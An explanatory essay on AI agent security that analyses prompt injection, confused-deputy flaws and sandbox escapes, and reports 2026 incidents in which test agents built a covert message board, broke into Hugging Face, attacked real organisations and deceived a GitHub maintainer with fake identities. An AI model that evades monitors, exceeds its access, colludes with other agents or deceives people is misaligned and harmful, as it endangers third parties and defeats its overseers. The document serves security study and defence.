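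The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection had become dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Training the model to ignore such lines, or marking the CV as data, makes the attack harder. But both methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and David C thought it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

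Companies that sell agents agree. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Newer models resist crude attempts much better. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), attackers have responded by writing messages like a con artist's, with a plausible business reason for each request. OpenAI says spotting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

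Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the point into a theorem. Imagine looking at a model's internal representation of a piece of text and guessing whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV),

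where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model. It is 0 if their representations follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best guess is still wrong 1% of the time.

For single words the overlap is obvious, since "restart" enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. Successful attacks make the assumption plausible, but the theorem does not quantify the error, which could be very rare. The theorem also does not cover systems that process instructions and data in separate pipelines or leave authorisation to an outside program. Models such as *ASIDE* (2025) partly separate instructions from data by representing them differently.

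The standard that Pant and colleagues show to be unattainable is also narrower than preventing all prompt injection. It requires a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its encoding. A model that met this standard perfectly could still act on a well-argued lie in a log file, because the lie is part of the text's meaning.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave much of the problem in place. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents often *should* follow instructions they find in data, as when an agent reads a web page to learn how to use an unfamiliar service, so banning this would make them much less useful. It also notes that false data can do harm without containing any instruction. If an agent believes a false log entry stating that last night's backup failed because port 22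 was closed, it will recommend opening the port.

### The confused deputy

The danger comes from what the agent has permission to do. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described the general pattern with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, recorded statistics about its own use. The operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could save these statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

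The user was allowed to supply the file name, and the compiler was allowed to write to that file. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and in Hardy's words it had "no way to keep them apart". It used the operators' authority to do something for the user that the user had no right to do. Security engineers now call such a program a confused deputy.

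Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse to write to any file in the directory, but some users had legitimate access there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to the file it identifies. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

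This remedy is a rule about form that works without anyone judging the user's motives. It also relies on the compiler's programmer knowing, at each line of code, on whose behalf the program is writing. A language model has no such line, because its decision to send a file depends on everything in its context at once, and it cannot reliably report which sentence led to the decision. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

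*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's authority usually passes through a chain of people, services and other agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the e-mails requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the second agent pays. The payment service can confirm that the caller's credentials are valid, but it cannot detect that a stranger's e-mail started the process.

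Something outside the model has to keep its authorities apart, because the model cannot. David C recommends controls that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, while the server agent reads the login log, it should be able to do no more than a stranger at the login screen.

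### An approved domain with somebody else's account behind it

In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two failures of this kind in its own products. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them, and he welcomed the article's detail.

One failure involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer. It executes code in a virtual machine, where it can reach only the folders the user has chosen. Network traffic leaves through a proxy, a program that checks each request against an allowlist. Anthropic's address is on that list because the product can't work without it.

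PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* made the flaw public in January 2026, two days after the product's release. A document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an Anthropic account that belonged to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. Three controls lay in the path of the files, and all of them worked as designed:

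| Control | What it checked | What it had no information about |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Which folders the agent could reach | Why the agent was reading a file |
| Proxy | Where each request was going | Whose account would receive the files |
| Anthropic's servers | Whether the account key was valid | Whether the request came from Cowork or from any other customer's program |

"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The allowlist permitted contact with Anthropic, which included uploading files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now recommends thinking of each entry as a grant of capabilities, because allowing an address allows every function available there.

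Anthropic fixed this by putting another proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. The proxy has to be inside the machine because a program outside it cannot determine where a request came from. The new rule resembles Hardy's capability, since one token both identifies the account and authorises its use. It is still a syntactic control, because the proxy compares tokens and does not examine the content of the files.

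According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Anthropic draws a conventional lesson: the virtual machine and other well-tested components held, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

Other companies' allowlists have failed in related ways. The technology publisher O'Reilly recounts how researchers at Noma in September 2025 got customer data out of Agentforce, an agent platform from the software company Salesforce. They put instructions in the description field of an ordinary web form, and the agent later read the form and sent the data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The researchers had bought that domain for about five dollars after its registration lapsed. A session token would not have helped, because the domain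 was still on the list after its owner changed.

The same reasoning applies to permitted commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it made an exception for ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that look-up could carry secrets out. Whoever made the exception was thinking of ping's purpose, but also permitted the look-up.

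### A harmful prompt from the legitimate user

In the Cowork case, one clue to the attack was that the harmful text came from an outsider's document. Anthropic's other example lacked that clue. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The e-mail looked like ordinary collaboration and the prompt like ordinary set-up instructions, but one of its steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

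The figure measures how reliably this one prompt worked, not how often Claude obeys harmful prompts in general. Anthropic has not published the prompt for others to test. The prompt worked because Anthropic's defences inside the model compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Claude had information about who submitted the text but not about who wrote it. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

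Anthropic classes this as direct prompt injection, though it is a poor fit for the usual definition, in which a model mistakes data for an instruction. Here the text was an instruction from an employee entitled to give one, and it was the employee who was confused. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have sent the credentials.

It might help if the model could tell pasted text from typed text. A chat program may record which words the user pasted, but the model normally receives one unmarked block. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how often this leads to mistakes when no attacker is involved. They gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7%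 to 66.7%. Adding a blank line did not significantly reduce the rate in any model, while explicit markers around the pasted text reduced it in 19, including Claude Opus 4.8, where it fell from 19% to 2%.

Panthi and colleagues report that Claude Code's chat box in the VS Code editor has marked longer pastes in this way since September 2026. The mark gives the model a reason to be more careful, but it would not have been enough in the exercise, because the employee pasted the prompt so that Claude would carry it out. Asking the user to approve each step is also unlikely to help much, since people who see many approval requests soon stop reading them.

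According to Anthropic, only the environment can stop such an attack. If a network rule blocks requests to unknown addresses, the credentials stay on the machine regardless of anyone's intent. If the sandbox prevents the agent from reading the credentials file, the agent can't send its contents. Neither rule depends on recognising the prompt as harmful, which matters because harmful prompts can also spread to other agents. When Anthropic's staff posted this one in an internal Slack channel to discuss it, somebody noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

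### What better rules can and cannot catch

In both cases, the agent sent requests only to allowed addresses and read only files it was permitted to read, so it broke no rule about form. This supports the argument that syntactic controls alone do not contain a useful system. Yet the remedies were also syntactic. Anthropic tied requests to a session, and for stolen credentials it recommends blocking outbound connections and keeping files out of the agent's reach. It concludes that agents still read files and open network connections like any other software, so mature security tools remain a viable way to contain them.

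Anthropic has kept tightening such rules, and its Claude Code release notes (2026) list two examples from September. One change lets a command in the sandbox declare which hosts it needs, and the program opens only those hosts, and only for that command. Another puts the results of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) under a header so that the model does not mistake their text for the session's own instructions. The restriction on hosts applies however the model interprets the text, while the header works only if the model follows it.

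O'Reilly argues for checking an agent's actions rather than the text that prompted them. Recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, but whether a payment exceeds $50,000 has a definite answer. A system that blocks payments above that limit will stop them even if the agent has been completely fooled. The check only works if the action is structured, with the payee and the amount in separate fields. If the agent writes a paragraph asking someone to pay, only a person or another language model can interpret it, and either could also be fooled.

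In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested how much finer rules add to a plain allowlist. Their monitor gives each agent a permission that specifies the purpose of its task, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may use. An agent can pass on a narrower permission to a helper but never a wider one, and cancelling a task cancels every permission derived from it. In ten constructed attacks, an agent either kept sending data after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while a plain allowlist blocked none. But someone still has to write the initial permission correctly. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

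Tran-Truong and colleagues also proved where such rules fail. Their result covers any monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data and to which destination, but ignores the content and length of the message. If such a monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it will also permit a message that replaces the harmless text with a secret and changes nothing else, because the monitor's inputs are the same.

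This happened in their tests with an agent that posted code-review comments in public. Of 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the agents' permissions, DelegateGuard let three through, all in those comments. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because they involved sending the same information to someone entitled to it. The monitor was also searching for a string the researchers had planted, and a paraphrase would have been harder to find. The misleading server report contains no secret, so such a monitor would have nothing to search for.

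## Were the sandbox failures of 2026 failures of form or of meaning?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute acted on real computers and people outside their tests. All three published detailed accounts, so these incidents are a better test of the argument than an invented server report.

Sometimes the agents got past their limits through a software flaw, which makes a program do something its designer did not intend, such as running code it should refuse. Sometimes they got past because of a misconfiguration, meaning someone had set a working control wrongly. And sometimes they used a permitted channel for a purpose nobody had foreseen. Flaws and misconfigurations are failures of form. Misuse of a permitted channel can be a failure of meaning, but only if the result depended on how a person, program or model understood a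 message.

### OpenAI's package service becomes a message board

OpenAI ran its agents in containers, which are sandboxes that share the host computer's operating-system kernel. Many containers had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended most agents to have no contact with one another. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted a package service called Artifactory inside its research network. Agents fetched packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from the internet.

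The first incidents happened during training. The later ones happened during ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the agents relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that lacks a file for its task leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it | Access they already had |
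| 13 May | Other agents start finding such notes, and later add their own | Access they already had |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | A software flaw |
| 26 June | Agents make themselves administrators of Artifactory | A software flaw |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic brings Artifactory down; staff rebuild it, which wipes the notes, and resume the tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | A software flaw |
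| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | Access they already had |
| 10 July | An agent posts 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets | Credentials exposed on the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and code | Software flaws and stolen credentials |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads staff to stop the tests | A published flaw and stolen keys |

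Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

The note of 12 May read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Nobody had designed Artifactory for messages, but the agents shared one set of credentials that let them write files as well as read them. OpenAI states that the agents built the board without exploiting any vulnerability. When staff rebuilt the service in July, they removed the shared credentials from new runs. Agents then found that they could still create folders, and put their messages in the folder names. Artifactory accepted the names because they were valid, regardless of the messages they contained.

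Lampson's two programs passed single bits by opening and closing a file, whereas these agents wrote messages in abbreviated English that any other agent that found them could understand. In its reasoning, one agent called the folders a "covert mailbox among agents".

The fullest account of the July board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that posting required only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The tests had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the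 board. The counts are approximate because METR had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

The board began when an agent whose task seemed impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They assigned one another work, placed holds on shared files and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. As with the server report, a signature could show who sent an order but not whether anyone should follow it.

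These messages changed what agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the reasoning of an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's system. The agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more authority than the first. The message worked like a prompt injection, but no outside attacker had planted it.

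The readers were unusually receptive, so this is not evidence of great persuasive skill. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined the attack. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed e-mailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

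### What the break-in required

The agents had to exploit flaws in Artifactory, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet, because the board did not give them a way onto it. They got into Hugging Face by using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed and then exploiting flaws in how its servers processed uploaded datasets. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

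Hugging Face's software processed a dataset and did what the dataset's author had arranged for it to do. The attack did not require anyone at Hugging Face to believe anything. It was much closer to SQL injection than to prompt injection, and engineers can fix the flaw as they fix SQL injection, by changing how the program handles its input.

The board and the break-in reinforced each other. Agents used the board to share ways of reaching the internet, and a credential that one agent found became available to hundreds. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a way to read files from its servers, and that the share then rose rapidly to over 90%. METR also thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, though it had difficulty telling how much of the coordination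 helped and how much was a distraction.

The software flaws made the break-in possible, and the messages explain much of its speed and size. If Artifactory had had no flaws, the agents could still have exchanged notes and cheated on their tests, but they could not have reached Hugging Face by this route. Any single agent could still have found the flaws without the board.

### The signals that staff saw

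In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan for open ports from within the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

By 5 July, the agents' traffic had brought Artifactory down, and responders found an administrator account that no person had created. They blocked the known flaw, revoked credentials and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

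Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the concession in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI wrote "should have" in the statement it published the same day.

The port-scan alert was a syntactic control, and it worked. Staff had the relevant facts three weeks before they stopped the tests, and no agent had talked them out of acting. They treated the events as an ordinary server compromise. Blocking the flaw and rebuilding the server is a reasonable response to such a compromise, but it does little about agents that have learned to look for one another.

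One of the missing controls, AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, would have worked on meaning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its models, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved how well they detect such behaviour after studying the incident. But the claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about what they were doing.

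### Anthropic's tests were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Three organisations were affected in total, and at least two of them had not noticed.

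The runs took place in environments provided by Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude got into the organisations' systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login, and did not need an advanced exploit.

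The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
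- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

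Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic has an interest in this reading, and Opus 4.7's behaviour after it recognised a real system does not fit that reading very well. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. But the evidence supports Anthropic on why the sandbox was open. Both companies thought a network connection was closed when it was open, and a simple connectivity test before the runs would have revealed this.

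The argument about persuasive output therefore explains almost nothing here. Meaning did matter in the input, because a false sentence in the instructions led Claude to treat real companies as part of an exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That change would have corrected the text Claude read but left the network open.

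### Agents that tried to persuade a maintainer

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, fits the semantic argument much better. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, made to compare two simulated networks that agents had to break into. In 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

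In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to appear harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it planted instructions for other AI systems to read.

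The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI saw no attempt to. They used their permitted connection to post text on a site that accepts text from anyone. Whether the malicious code got into the project depended on how one person interpreted that text. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific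 instructions to deceive.

AISI discovered the incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The form of the traffic triggered the alert, and staff discovered the fake identities only when they read the agent's transcript. If the agent had deceived the maintainer over an ordinary connection, there might have been no alert.

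AISI's ten runs out of 122 (about 8%) can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500), because AISI deliberately connected every run to the internet and gave the agents a very hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made seem impossible within the rules. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort, and AISI is unsure how far that agent believed the people it was dealing with were real. The incident shows that a current model can turn to deceiving strangers when a task is difficult, though it did not succeed in this case. It does not show how often the model would do so elsewhere.

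### How strong are the sandboxes themselves?

The incidents happened under particular conditions, so they do not show how well a typical sandbox would hold against an agent trying to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures this directly. Its test, SandboxEscapeBench, puts an agent in a container with instructions to read a file on the host machine. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes from the container is still contained. Each of the 18 tasks includes a known weakness, ranging from careless settings to kernel flaws, and experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5.

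In the first results, from March 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. They easily exploited common configuration mistakes, but succeeded in only 40% of attempts at difficulty 3 and none at 4 or 5. An attempt often cost about a dollar. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of these early results, notes that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed vulnerability.

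Those results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from a higher token limit, which the researchers raised from 2.5 million to 100 million per attempt for the newer models. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the agent crashed the sandbox, which then stopped responding.

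Models also found four unintended ways out that the researchers had overlooked, even though they build sandbox tests for a living. Some of these used default login details left in the outer virtual machine. This supports Marchand and colleagues' advice that developers not rely on an ordinary container alone.

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested a stronger barrier in August. One of its engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to escape from a virtual machine on his own computer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports three escapes, although the first crashed the host before it was complete. After each one, the engineer updated his software and let the agent try again. The first two escapes used flaws that other people had already found. The third took about 12 hours and also used three previously unknown flaws.

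The computer was easier to attack than a well-run server would be, because it used an older version of Linux and its owner had turned off some of the processor's protections. But he had rebuilt the virtual-machine software from the latest source code before the third escape, so installing updates promptly would not have been enough. He concluded that "you can no longer assume a mere VM will contain" an advanced agent. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual-machine system with far fewer features to attack, though it did crash the host. This result supports Anderson's requirement that the component people rely on should be small enough to check.

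Neither test measured persuasion. Marchand and colleagues explicitly excluded persuading operators and evaluators, and the agent at Trail of Bits had nobody to persuade. The tests do show that form-based controls are weaker in practice than in theory, and an agent that can find an unknown flaw overnight has less need to persuade an administrator.

### The case that these were ordinary security failures

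The best objection to the semantic reading is that better conventional security would have stopped nearly everything that went wrong. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos made this case soon after the disclosures, calling the OpenAI incident more of a containment story than an attacker story and arguing that 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly observes that in most of the recent cases it reviewed, the agent used network access that someone had given it deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox. In one of these cases, a consumer's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking because the booking system never checked who was making the request.

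Most of the incidents do have a plain remedy:

| Failure | What made it possible | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange notes | A permitted channel | Give each agent its own package store, or one it cannot write to |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Flaws in Artifactory | Remove the service, or cut it off from the internet |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Revoke the credentials and isolate the code that processes uploads |
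| Agents take over an OpenAI cluster | A published flaw and stolen keys | Patch promptly and replace keys after a breach |
| Claude attacks three organisations | A misconfigured network | Check for internet access before each test |
| An agent pressures a GitHub maintainer | Internet access given on purpose | Allow only the sites that the task needs |

Stopping the run on 27 June would also have prevented, or at least postponed, the attack on Hugging Face. The organisations have mostly responded with measures of this kind. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected environment and moved the agents' code into virtual machines. AISI is adding finer network controls, and Anthropic is checking its suppliers more carefully.

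This objection is largely right about what caused the break-ins. It almost fully explains Anthropic's incidents. At OpenAI, it explains how the agents reached the internet and Hugging Face, and it points to an easy way the message board could have been prevented. The Hugging Face attack was not a case of a clever AI talking its way out of a sandbox.

But the remedies are harder to apply before a failure than they look afterwards. OpenAI knew that agents could reach Artifactory and had accepted this because the agents needed packages. Nobody can patch an unknown flaw, so the only safe course was to do without the service or confine it as tightly as the agents, and either makes some work slower or impossible. Organisations will keep making such exceptions wherever agents have to be useful.

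Some of the proposed safeguards are also unconventional. OpenAI found in early experiments that its production software and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. Standing instructions work only through a model's interpretation of them, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors have to interpret the text they check. If these safeguards are part of good security for AI agents, it already includes controls on meaning.

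The objection is weakest for AISI's incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's own models got online through a misconfiguration, while AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A shorter list of allowed sites would have protected the maintainer only if it had excluded GitHub. But an agent whose job is to contribute code to public projects needs access to GitHub, and a message that deceives a maintainer has the same form as one that helps him.

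### Agents isolated one by one

In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and the evidence he presents gives each side some support. He is scathing about OpenAI's conventional security. By his account, staff saw the message board in May and did nothing, and when they rebuilt the server in July, they failed to patch a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

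Green also points to behaviour that patching does not address. Agents used their only permitted route to the network to divide up work. OpenAI's alignment researchers have released evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, instructions that make each model that reads them spread them further, although Green notes that nobody has yet seen one in the wild. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the internet's system for looking up names, to reach a remote chatbot. The exception for the ping command in Claude Code had made a similar look-up possible.

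Stronger sandboxes would not solve the problem of the message board. Suppose a thousand agents each run in a flawless virtual machine, and all of them can write to one package store. Even if no agent escapes and every sandbox passes its tests, the agents can still share discoveries through the store, and one can post "GO" to another that is hesitating. An engineer who certified each sandbox separately would miss this channel, because it arises from how the sandboxes are connected.

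Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only trusted or equally confined programs addresses part of the problem. Artifactory had an internet connection that the agents lacked, and it held files from all of them, so OpenAI should have confined it or established that it was trustworthy before letting the agents use it. Giving each agent a separate store, wiped after every run, would have satisfied the rule and ended the agents' message board without anyone having to read the messages.

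AISI's agents passed information through GitHub rather than a shared store of this kind. One agent left public messages there offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI had isolated the runs in virtual machines, but the agents could all read the same public website. AISI could have blocked the site, or kept the agents from posting on it, but this would have made its tests somewhat less realistic.

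The other approach is to train agents to ignore instructions from sources without authority, and OpenAI is building environments to do this. The training should help, since some agents on the board refused to take part. But the decision still depends on how the model reads the text, which is the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

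## Can a contained AI influence the people who operate it?

OpenAI's agents wrote to other agents, while the agent in the server example writes to an administrator. People argued about how easily an AI could sway such a person long before anyone measured it, and much of that argument goes back to a game.

### The AI-box games

In 2002, some people who expected very advanced AI thought there was a simple way to keep it safe: its programmers would run it on sealed hardware, communicate with it only by text, and release it only once they were convinced it was harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of such systems, answered that an AI far more intelligent than people would persuade them to release it. The plan's supporters replied that they could always say no.

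Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself, with a sceptic as the gatekeeper. The two talked in a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he still refused to let the AI out at the end. The stake was $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

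Other people have repeated the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two wins, one in each role. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in.

These results are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal". They come from a handful of games between volunteers, who reported the outcomes themselves. Under Yudkowsky's rules, players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, so outsiders can't check what persuaded the gatekeeper or whether the two had agreed to fake the result. Winners also have more reason than losers to write about their games. The gatekeepers risked almost nothing by giving in, and a human played the AI in every game.

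The rules also favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the whole agreed time, has sole power to release the AI, and can't consult friends or a committee. If he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If he wants to test a cure for cancer that the AI has offered, the AI player supplies the test results. Tuxedage later barred gatekeepers from browsing Facebook or answering every message with "k". One rule helps the gatekeeper, who loses only if he releases the AI deliberately. Accepting a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape doesn't count as a loss.

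Most of what the rules forbid are precautions a sensible organisation would take, so the games tested a lone person with no procedures to fall back on. They are still some evidence about how such a person would behave. Yudkowsky came to accept only opponents who wanted to rely on such a box and who said they could not imagine being persuaded. If the reports are honest, another human persuaded some of them within hours. An operator's confidence that he would refuse is therefore a weak safeguard.

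### Closing the text channel

The programmers could respond by removing the conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this in 2010, imagining AI developed inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, while researchers watched from outside to see whether it was benign. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system has to affect us somehow to be useful or even interesting. Even watching it lets information pass from its world into ours. The researchers also control the exits, so what they see can affect whether they open them.

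It is hard to dispute that an AI with useful output influences the people who use it, but this establishes only that some influence is unavoidable, which is also true of a pocket calculator. Chalmers argued that a system vastly more intelligent than people could use its knowledge of human psychology to work out what would persuade them, so if it wanted to leave, it almost certainly would. His argument assumes that for any operator some message would work, that the channel can carry it, and that the system can find it. Nobody has shown this for people in general, let alone for people following a procedure.

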